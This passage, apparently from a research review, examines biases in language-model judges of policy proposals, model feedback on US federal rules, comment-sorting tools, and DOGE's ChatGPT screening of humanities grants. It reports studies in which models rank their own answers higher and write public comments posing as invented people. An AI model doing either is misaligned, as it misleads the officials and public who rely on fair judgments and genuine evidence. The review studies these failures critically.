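The models were much less sensitive to whether the English resembled that of native or non-native speakers. Both kinds of rewriting were grammatical, and none of the six models clearly preferred either. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) similarly found that sophisticated writing and moderate spelling errors made little difference to the scores a model-based system gave written test answers, while repeating text usually lowered them.

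Persuasive wording can also raise a judge's score for a wrong answer, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists among the known biases of model judges. But *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, found signs that the substance of a legal argument influenced the judge too, although the effect was statistically significant in less than a third of the set-ups.

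### Common arguments

A proposal can also appeal to a judge because its content is familiar. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same public questions, mostly from a New York Times debate series. Within a debate, 65% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of the models'.

The researchers then tested six automatic evaluators. Some were language models instructed to act as judges, and others were reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. All six tended to rank essays with common arguments above those with unique ones. Among the human essays, the common arguments won in 59 to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, although the lowest figure could be due to chance.

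Suppose one proposal argues that free buses help people on low incomes get to work. Another argues that drivers on the busiest route spend a fifth of each trip selling tickets, so free boarding would let the city run the same service with one fewer bus. The second argument is more specific and easier to check, but a judge that prefers common arguments might score it lower.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure which arguments were better, and an argument may be common because it is good. A preference for common arguments is more worrying when the common view is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy evaluations from published research and found that they systematically failed on cases with counter-intuitive results. A brief could therefore get a high score by making the intuitive case for a policy that doesn't work, even if the brief isn't especially polished.

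When a person and a model made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, which scores creative writing, had no clear preference. The models' essays may have been better written, but a city that uses one model to draft proposals and another to judge them could favour the same few arguments at both stages.

A language model can give a polished argument a low score if the argument conflicts with the model's trained beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were. Bare assertions that matched a model's trained beliefs scored 6 or 7 out of 7, while well-made arguments for the opposite view scored 1 or 2, even when the models were told to judge only the rhetoric.

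### A model's own drafts

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score text from itself or its own model family higher. The claim in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ favoured their own policy recommendations has little support in the paper's figures. The judges scored recommendations from 1 to 3, and these are the differences between a judge's average score for its own recommendations and for the other model's:

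| Judge | Written without an example | Written after one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.02 | -0.21 |
| Command R+ | -0.04 | +0.09 |

Each judge preferred its own recommendations in one condition and its rival's in the other. The scores also measured how closely a recommendation matched one written by people, not how good it was.

Much stronger evidence comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

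The size of the effect varied greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other models did, giving them an average rank of about 1.7 instead of 4.7. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other models ranked it about second, so its high self-ranking was mostly justified by their standards. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was only 0.32 places.

The models can't have relied on names, because the researchers hid them, and revealing them slightly reduced the effect. A model may favour its own writing style. It may also repeat a mistake when it judges, for example by recommending the wrong drug and then approving an answer that recommends it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test should check whether a judge favours its own bad answers more than equally bad answers from a similarly capable model. Ansari and colleagues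 haven't finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so it isn't clear which judges were right.

Self-preference isn't inevitable. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of AI-generated research proposals, Qwen3.6-27B showed almost none towards systems from its own model family.

### Evidence from policy texts

Most of this evidence comes from research ideas, scientific papers and essays. None of these studies gave a model the same policy proposal in several styles and compared the scores, which would be the most direct test. *Sci2Pol* (2025) uses a model judge on policy briefs, but it scores a full brief's content and style together, so its results can't separate the two.

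In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) use two cases to argue that an output can be plausible or score highly and still lack the reasoning and attention to context that the task requires. Two cases can show that this happens, but they are too few to estimate how often.

Style bias could be weaker or stronger for policy proposals than for research ideas. A missing source of money is easier to notice than a missing detail in a machine learning method, which should make proposals with weak content easier to catch. But people also write policy proposals to win political support, so visionary language is normal in them, and a judge may be less likely to treat it as a warning sign.

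### People and polish

Polished presentation can sway human readers too, including on policy questions. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) organised 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. When 3,234 people in the UK compared excerpts, all nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students for persuasiveness.

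The debates also had formal rules, under which a debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. In the ranking based on these results, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The set-up that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o with several agents and a database of arguments, came 13th.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that rhetorical polish and logical strength are different. This is plausible, but the formal ranking is a poor measure of logic. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could rank high with bad arguments. The readers also only had to say which model was more persuasive, and they might have been more critical if they had been deciding how to spend 12 million euros.

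People and models may respond to different aspects of presentation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with preliminary evidence that human reviewers rated research abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native. Non-native-seeming English hardly affected the six models. In Soumik's test, formatting influenced most of the models more than it influenced the two people. An official who reviews a model's verdict may therefore notice some of its bias about style, but could add some of their own.

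### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style, but this has produced mixed results. When Ji and colleagues told the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, Qwen3.5-27B's recognition of better content rose from 51% to 76%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 76% to 48%. The average across the four general-purpose models and all conditions rose only from 50% to 55%.

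Having a separate model describe the style of each text to the judge worked much better. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it raised the judge's recognition of better content to 76%. When style and content favored different texts, the judge chose the one with better content 90% of the time, up from 55%. The average style gap fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. The small model was probably trained on the same kinds of rewriting used in the test, so it may do worse on proposals by real officials and lobbyists. When an ordinary language model described the style instead, it overcorrected, and the style gap rose to 1.00.

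Soumik compared nine remedies for model judges. The best combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair of answers in both orders. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller or uncertain gains for the other three models. The human preferences were between general chatbot answers, so the gains don't show that the judges became less sensitive to style.

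Changing the prompt did little to reduce some biases. Three neutral rewordings of the reviewer's instructions barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for confident papers. In the medical study, self-preference was almost the same with and without a rubric. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should at least keep one model's preferences from deciding the result. An official who used GPT to draft a proposal could ask a model from another company to judge it.

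A city could also have a model rewrite every proposal in the same plain format before judging it. This would remove the headings, the grand language and much of the difference in writing skill, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy. Rewriting could also change a proposal's content, as it did in 2 of the 40 plain rewrites in the human check by Ji and colleagues, so the drafters should approve the plain version before it goes to the judge.

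Specific questions can help with hollow proposals. The question "Which source of income will replace the 12 million euros?" exposes the hollow bus proposal, however well it is written. The flawed version would pass this test because it names parking charges. To find its flaw, the official has to ask the judge to calculate how much the charges would raise if drivers parked for half as long.

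## Model feedback on United States federal rules

Congress passes laws in fairly general terms, and federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency write the detailed rules that put them into effect. For most new rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and answer the significant points when it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this process notice and comment.

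For example, the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines notify passengers each time staff loaded or unloaded their wheelchairs. One commenter said airlines should have to notify passengers when a wheelchair was not on board, but not necessarily at every loading, because of cost and technical limits. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether the wheelchair is in the hold, and whether it was too big or heavy to fit.

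*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies. The researchers used language models to split the comments into separate claims and link each claim to the part of the draft rule it addressed. By their count, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered and partly agreed with another 11%. Comments can therefore change a rule, so they are a useful comparison for a model's criticisms of a draft.

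### What the models criticised

Spangher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 558 rulemakings, in which commenters had made 43,371 distinct claims. The test had three steps:

1. Give the model a list of the draft's provisions (single requirements, permissions or bans) and ask for the claims that members of the public are likely to make about them.
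2. Find up to three human claims from the same rulemaking that most resemble each model claim.
3. Have GPT-4o mini decide whether the two claims in each pair make the same point, related points, different points or opposite points.

Depending on the model, 18 to 30% of the model's claims made the same point as a human claim. More than half made a new point on a topic that people had raised. These numbers are hard to interpret because people also make points that no other commenter makes, and the results don't include the share of one person's claims that match someone else's.

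The models spread their criticism evenly, commenting on 78 to 99% of a draft's provisions, while all the human commenters together covered 46%. Such broad coverage may be useful to an official who wants a checklist, but it doesn't show which provisions matter most to the people they affect. On the bus proposal, a model might comment equally on the timetable, the ticket machines and the parking charges, while residents write almost entirely about the charges.

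The claims also differed in kind:

| Type of claim | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appeals to values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draws on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first three rows describe the request in a claim, and the others describe how the claim is argued. A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or lacks details about how it will work. The model that reviewed grant applications also tended to raise compliance points that experienced reviewers considered minor.

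The test may have encouraged these claims. The models received one-sentence summaries of the provisions, without the agency's reasons, evidence or cost estimates, so they could easily complain about missing details. The prompt also asked for specific claims about specific provisions, which probably favoured amendments over outright opposition.

The researchers prompted the models to predict what the public would say, although the paper describes the task as asking how a rule should change. A model might write different criticism if an official asked for the model's own assessment. An official might also get better results today, because the models all predate late 2026 and the researchers ran the GPT-5 models with little reasoning.

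The test measures how closely a model's criticism resembles the public's, not whether it is right. If a model finds a budget error that every commenter missed, that finding counts as a failure. The dataset also records which comments agencies accepted, so researchers could run a more useful test by measuring how often a model raises the points in those comments. This would still be an imperfect measure, because an agency can accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

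### Agreement with governments, industry and unions

To find out whose side the models took, Spangher and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the model and the commenter made the same point or opposite points:

agreement = same / (same + opposite)

Suppose a model makes the same point as a union in 48 pairs and the opposite point in 52. Its agreement with unions is 48%. These were the results for five groups of commenters:

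| Model | Governments | Industry | Individuals | Advocacy groups | Labour unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 59% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 41% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 49% | 46% |

Four models agreed most with governments, and GPT-5 agreed most with industry. "Governments" means public bodies that sent comments, such as state agencies, so high agreement with them doesn't mean that a model supported the federal agency's draft. Four models agreed least with unions, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with expert organisations, at 40%. Unions tend to be on the left, so the left-wing lean that most models show on political questionnaires would not predict this pattern.

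GPT-5's last place for unions could be due to chance, but its higher agreement with industry than with advocacy groups probably isn't. The union figures are less certain because they come from only 170 to 374 pairs per model.

Spangher and colleagues give two reasons why the models agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. First, the models hedged. The same model argued both for and against 18% of the human claims in this comparison, and 33% of the union claims. Second, the models tended to favor procedural, scientific and economic arguments and oppose arguments about safety, health and the environment. About three-quarters of the union claims were about safety.

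The models' average agreement was 44% with unions and 54% with the other groups. Giving the unions' claims the same mix of subjects as the other groups' claims raised the figure for unions to 49%, so by this estimate subject matter explains about half the gap.

The study's deeper explanation is that draft rules are full of section numbers and legal terms, which may lead a model to write like the lawyers and agency staff who draft them. Governments and industry write in much the same style. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Researchers could test it by describing the same rules in everyday language and checking whether the models raise more safety concerns.

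The evidence in the appendix doesn't support the main text's claim that models agree with unions even less than other commenters do. In comparisons of human claims from different rulemakings at the same agency, people agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23 to 36% of the time. The appendix concludes that the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters were. The fairest comparison would be within the same rulemaking, but only six of those pairs involved a union.

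The results also depend on the model that matched the claims. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing GPT-4o mini's verdicts agreed with it on 87% (kappa 0.80), which is high agreement but on a small sample. The "opposite" verdict matters most here and was the least reliable. When four other models re-examined pairs that GPT-4o mini had labelled as opposite, they confirmed only 18 to 33% of those labels and mostly called the claims related. Two other judges still put unions below the other groups, so that pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. But they ranked the models differently, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between models.

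### Asking a model to speak for a group

An official who worries about missing the unions' view could ask a model to comment as a union. Spangher and colleagues tried this with seven roles, including a union, a company, a law firm and an ordinary citizen. For the union role, they told the model to focus on worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards.

Combining all seven roles increased the models' coverage of the human claims by 12 to 27 percentage points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of model claims that matched a human one changed by at most 2.2 points.

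Giving a model a role changed its position more than it changed how accurately the model represented what a group wanted. Claims that a model wrote in a group's role matched that group's real claims only slightly more often than chance would predict. GPT-5 agreed with real unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body, 61% when it had no role, and 51% when it wrote as an ordinary citizen.

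Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules worked better than giving it a role. The share of its claims that matched a human's claim rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. An official who wants to know what bus drivers think of free fares should therefore give the model some of the drivers' past statements, or ask the drivers directly. Drivers may know that free night buses attract people who have nowhere else to sleep, which the text of the proposal wouldn't mention.

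The models were much better at sounding like the public. Between 65 and 80% of the writing techniques in their full-length comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in human comments on the same rule. GPT-5 introduced itself as a small-business owner in the Midwest with a modest delivery fleet when asked to write as a real member of the public would. GPT-5 mini, given the role of a citizen, described friends and cousins who had taken second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut its shifts.

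Public comments that a language model writes in the voices of invented people are made-up evidence, and an agency that received them might treat them as first-hand accounts of a rule's effects. The usual protection against mass campaigns is to group comments with nearly identical wording, but that wouldn't catch these comments if a model worded each one differently.

### Sorting comments at the Department of Agriculture

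Agencies also use models to sort the comments they receive. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of model changes the result. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 1,260 comments on a Department of Agriculture rule about the food shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. They asked each model to decide whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and to name its main argument in one or two words.

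On the first task, each of the four models averaged between 93 and 96% accuracy across five versions of the prompt, tested on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But all four agreed on the main argument in only 1.4% of the comments. GPT-5.4 used an average of 237 different labels and Mistral used 137.

A convenience store worker who opposed the rule commented that the shop already stocked more fresh food than before, and that having to display a fixed number of each product would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the main argument "small store burden", and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official reading a summary that counts comments by label would see different counts depending on the model.

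The 1.4% figure overstates the disagreement, because models can describe the same argument in different words. In one case that the paper counts as deep disagreement, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Food Access" and "Access Concerns", and all four models recognised that the comment opposed the rule.

In a fairer comparison, the four models chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for these comments. All four chose the same category for 29.9% of comments, and they split between two categories for another 49%. Some disagreement was still unavoidable because the models had to choose one category per comment, even when a comment contained several arguments, and categories such as "Nutrition" and "Health" overlap.

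A model's accuracy at recognising support and opposition was also a poor guide to its accuracy at recognising arguments. Mistral was the best at recognising support and opposition with the open prompts, but the worst at identifying arguments. With the 17 categories, it matched the human label for the main argument only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini. An agency that tested models only on support and opposition could have chosen Mistral without discovering this weakness.

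All these figures come from one rule. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine form letters, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having a person review the comments on which they disagree. This uses limited staff time sensibly, but it won't catch errors that the models share. If all four models overlook the worker's point about spoiled food, the comment won't reach the reviewer.

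The models' labels may also influence the reviewer. In a smaller test, a person labelled 40 comments, then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. The person changed 21 labels, 12 of them to an interpretation a model had suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements. In one case, the person decided that their original label had been too narrow after seeing a passage a model had quoted. The test involved only one person, so it can't show how common over-reliance would be. An agency could reduce the risk by having staff read a sample of comments before they see any labels.

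In notice-and-comment rulemaking, finding every significant argument matters more to a federal agency than counting supporters, because comments aren't votes and the agency may have to answer a point that only one person raised. A model that misclassifies an unusual legal objection as a comment about cost could therefore cause more trouble than one that miscounts a thousand form letters.

### Current use in federal agencies

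According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a Bloomberg Law report (Lee, 2026), gives two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation's published plans for AI include a system that sorts comments by category and detects their sentiment.

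In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. Software now does this much faster. But the evidence from the Department of Agriculture comments suggests that agencies should trust a model's count of supporters and opponents more than its summary of their reasons.

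The Department of Transportation has also planned to use Google's Gemini to write rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department had demonstrated AI drafting tools to its staff in December 2025. The department's top lawyer said it didn't need "the perfect rule" and wanted "good enough", according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Tech Policy Press quotes a claim that Gemini could produce a draft in 20 minutes.

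A quick first draft does little harm if experts then spend months checking it, but staff may treat it as nearly finished because it looks like a rule. The models in *DOCKET* imitated the style of public comments much better than their substance, and draft rules have an even more standard style.

Models may also help choose which rules to repeal. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). According to the same article, the administration is cutting the federal workforce, which could leave fewer people to check a model's choices.

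Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that models are well suited to finding rules that duplicate one another or depart from the law that authorises them. The foundation favours deregulation, but using models for a first search is reasonable. Both tasks involve comparing texts, which is what the model reviewing grant applications did best. Deciding whether a rule is worth keeping is much harder. A model can compare a rule on truck brakes with the law behind it, but the text doesn't show how many crashes the rule prevents.

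Repealing a rule also requires notice and comment. Officials generally have to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). An agency could use the same model to select the brake rule for repeal, draft the repeal and sort the objections. If the model gives too little weight to safety arguments when selecting the rule, it may do so again when sorting truck drivers' objections.

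### Legal challenges

In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies make with AI. Betsy Southerland, a former director of science and technology in the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Water, was one of the people who discussed the legal risks with Lee.

The main concern is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, but nobody can generally explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lauren McFerran, director of the technology institute at the union federation AFL-CIO, made a similar argument to a panel that Government Executive covered. Courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, which may be impossible to check if the agency relies on a "black box" AI system.

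This objection is much stronger for some uses than others. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out. If a model sorts the comments, and officials read the important ones and write their own reasons, a court can examine those reasons as usual. But if an agency repeals the brake rule because a model put it on a list, officials may have no reasons of their own to offer. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't help, because it could confabulate an explanation.

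An agency can also lose in court without anyone having to look inside the model. Tech Policy Press lists several duties that an agency could breach by relying too heavily on AI:

- It has to weigh the relevant factors. A model that drafts the brake repeal might leave out the cost of crashes.
- It has to defend any model it relies on. Officials may be unable to do so if they never tested it on comments that people had labelled.
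- It has to answer significant comments. A sorting tool might put a trucking company's safety data under "general opposition", where nobody reads it.
- It must not decide before it has considered the comments. A plan to rescind half of all rules could suggest that the agency had already made up its mind.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation supports AI-assisted deregulation, but it expects that a court could find a final rule full of errors "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for striking down a poorly reasoned decision. It says this could happen even if an error is minor and easy to correct. A made-up section number of the kind Claude Haiku produced for Romanian bills would be an obvious target for a company challenging a rule.

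Some critics worry about deliberate misuse. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to label humanities grants as related to diversity or not. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the same panel that officials could just as easily filter out comments that mention race or gender. *DOCKET* suggests that comments could also lose influence unintentionally, if a tool is worse at recognising arguments about safety or fairness than arguments about procedure.

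Outsiders can't check for either problem unless they know how an agency uses its tools. Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that lawyers found it hard to learn why, how and when environmental agencies were using AI. According to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, has advised that agencies might prioritise transparency partly to allow outside review.

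It isn't clear that the law requires an agency to disclose every use of AI. Ascher, a policy lawyer, suggests that the public could press for disclosure through notice and comment. If a commenter gives legal and policy reasons for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned response. A useful request about a comment-sorting tool would cover the model, the prompt, the categories and the results of any check against human readers.

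## How governments and NGOs use these tools, and what changes in the policy process

British officials also use language models in policy work, mostly to gather or sort evidence. There are fewer documented cases of models judging the proposals themselves. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Solaun Boada, 2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. A tool that finds studies of free buses in other cities informs a council's decision. But if a tool gives the bus proposal a low score that keeps it off the council's agenda, the tool has determined the decision, even though the council formally has the last word.

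### Tools that gather evidence

Nesta's Policy Atlas finds and summarises research on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which officials used the tool for several weeks on questions they were already working on. The Department of Health and Social Care had 40 users, the Cabinet Office had 10, and other departments also took part.

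Users mostly valued the tool for quick overviews and for comparing what other countries had tried. A research officer at the health department said it had saved a lot of time on an urgent request, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. The feedback came from usage data, chat channels and short interviews with people who had completed real tasks. It shows what those users liked, but not whether the tool found the right studies or led to better advice.

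Gathering evidence can also involve judging it. Policy Atlas also shows users how strong the evidence for a policy is, so an official may never read a study of free buses that the tool presents as weak. Through interviews, Nesta also identified two possible uses that are closer to judging: helping central teams challenge the claims in a department's proposal, and helping the Treasury test what new spending would achieve.

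Even a plain summary depends on choices that someone has to make. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways, which *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes. Each method had to sort the content into themes:

- By hand: five experts read the documents and noticed assumptions and connections that the texts left unstated.
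- In a chat window: a custom version of GPT-4 followed a written protocol and produced 713 labels, each with a quotation. The researchers grouped them into 12 themes.
- By script: a program sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions. This produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine.
- By word statistics: a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics without quotations.

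All four methods found the same main subjects, such as human rights and security, but differed in cost, depth and how easily a reader could check the result. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. They argue that the officials accountable for the evidence should decide, and they recommend the chat method as the default because it leaves the interpretation to analysts.

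The researchers had to decide which of the 57 themes to merge, so the process was not fully automatic. Suppose a city runs a similar script on residents' comments about free buses and finds separate themes for safety at night, crowding and late buses. An analyst who merges all three into "service quality" removes safety from the summary that councillors read, even though the model found it.

The conclusion that no technical criterion exists is a little too strong. Once officials know what they need, they can test for it. For example, if they need every objection that could end up in court, they can measure how many known objections each method finds. The study also covers only one set of documents, and it used a model from 2024, whose trouble with very long texts probably matters less now.

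### Sorting consultation responses

The British government has published more figures on Consult, its own tool for sorting responses to public consultations into themes. An early live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,000 responses. According to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Their corrections to the rest barely changed which themes were most common.

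Consult's F1 score in that test was 0.76. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a resident's comment on free buses mentions cost, crowding and safety at night, and a tool labels it with only cost and crowding. Both labels are right, so precision is 1. The tool found two of the three themes, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. A tool could therefore score 0.8 while missing a third of the themes people raised. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements Consult needs.

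The largest published use was a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

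Those two percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each human group had one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, a third human group that matched each of the other two 55% of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult's lead on them is much smaller than the percentages suggest. They were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups themselves.

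The government also says Consult sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. But Consult only sorted responses, and the commission that ran the review made the recommendations. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says its policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four organisations' campaigns, many as answers to standard survey questions.

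With the work divided this way, people spent their time on the most detailed evidence, but officials were less likely to read an unusual point if it came from a member of the public. That matters less when the aim is to find the most common views than in American rulemaking, where an agency may have to answer an argument that only one person made.

The government is still using Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans to make it more widely available in 2027. Its estimate that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year is therefore a projection.

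### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented case of a government using a model as a judge is the cancellation of American humanities grants in April 2025. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose which grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, to cancel. They ended more than 1,400, worth over 100 million dollars. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), by the federal judge who heard the grantees' case, describes how they did it.

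The endowment's own staff had already rated grants by how far they promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the Trump administration wanted to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to re-examine the grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. The process had four steps:

1. Fox took the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.
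2. He asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in less than 120 characters.
3. He added the answers to the staff's ratings to make lists of grants to cancel, each with a "DEI rationale".
4. He and Cavanaugh presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI" without saying how the project related to DEI. It also answered yes for an anthology of stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. One of the cancelled grants was $350,000 for a museum's new heating and cooling system (Fortune, 2026).

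The wording of the question made such answers likely, because even a slight connection to DEI means that a project relates to it "at all". Fox also didn't define DEI or know how ChatGPT understood it. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the wording alone could explain most of the result.

Asking ChatGPT a better question might not have saved many grants. The lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived. A senior official at the endowment testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also wanted to cut grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT may therefore have mattered less for judging grants than for quickly writing reasons for a decision that Fox and Cavanaugh had largely made.

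In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

### Experiments, foundations and charities

Other attempts to have models judge policies are much smaller. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a pilot in which a model played stakeholders who criticised a draft policy and suggested changes. The model kept the changes that satisfied more of the requirements, then repeated the process. For a strategy to reduce violent crime, this produced a more detailed draft than a single request did.

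RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. Even that use depends on how well the model plays its roles, and the models that wrote as unions or companies in *DOCKET* represented those groups' wishes poorly. A city could use the method to find obvious gaps in its bus proposal, but it would still have to ask real drivers and passengers.

There is little evidence on foundations and charities. La Caixa uses a model judge to screen research applications, but these aren't policy proposals. Nesta is a charitable foundation, but its Policy Atlas gathers evidence for governments and doesn't choose what Nesta funds. Neither example shows how well a charity would do if it used a model to decide which policies to campaign for.

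### Relying too much on a score

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when checking it would have shown it was wrong. An official with 60 proposals and one afternoon has a strong reason to accept the model's scores without checking them. Checking a score of 4 out of 10 means reading the whole draft, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The score alone also doesn't show what lowered it.

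The humanities case shows how little officials can check a model's answers before acting on them. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with an answer. The errors weren't hard to find. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that they didn't connect the grants to DEI. One of those grants was for digitising old medical books with paper flaps.

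But this is only partly a case of over-reliance. Fox was looking for grants to cancel, and he later defended some of ChatGPT's answers under oath. He may have accepted the answers because they suited him rather than because he trusted the tool. An official with no stake in the outcome might check them more carefully.

The evaluation of Consult in Scotland is more reassuring, because reviewers changed the themes for 40% of responses rather than approving everything. But they took a median of only 23 seconds per response, and the figures don't show whether Consult was right about the other 60% or the reviewers missed its mistakes. At that speed, the 22 hours of checking in the water review would cover about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total.

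An experiment would give much better evidence than either case. Researchers could give officials policy proposals, show half of the officials a model's scores, and deliberately make some of those scores wrong. If officials who see a wrong score make more mistakes than those who see none, the score is misleading them. An agency could run a simpler version by putting false labels on some of the responses that its staff check.

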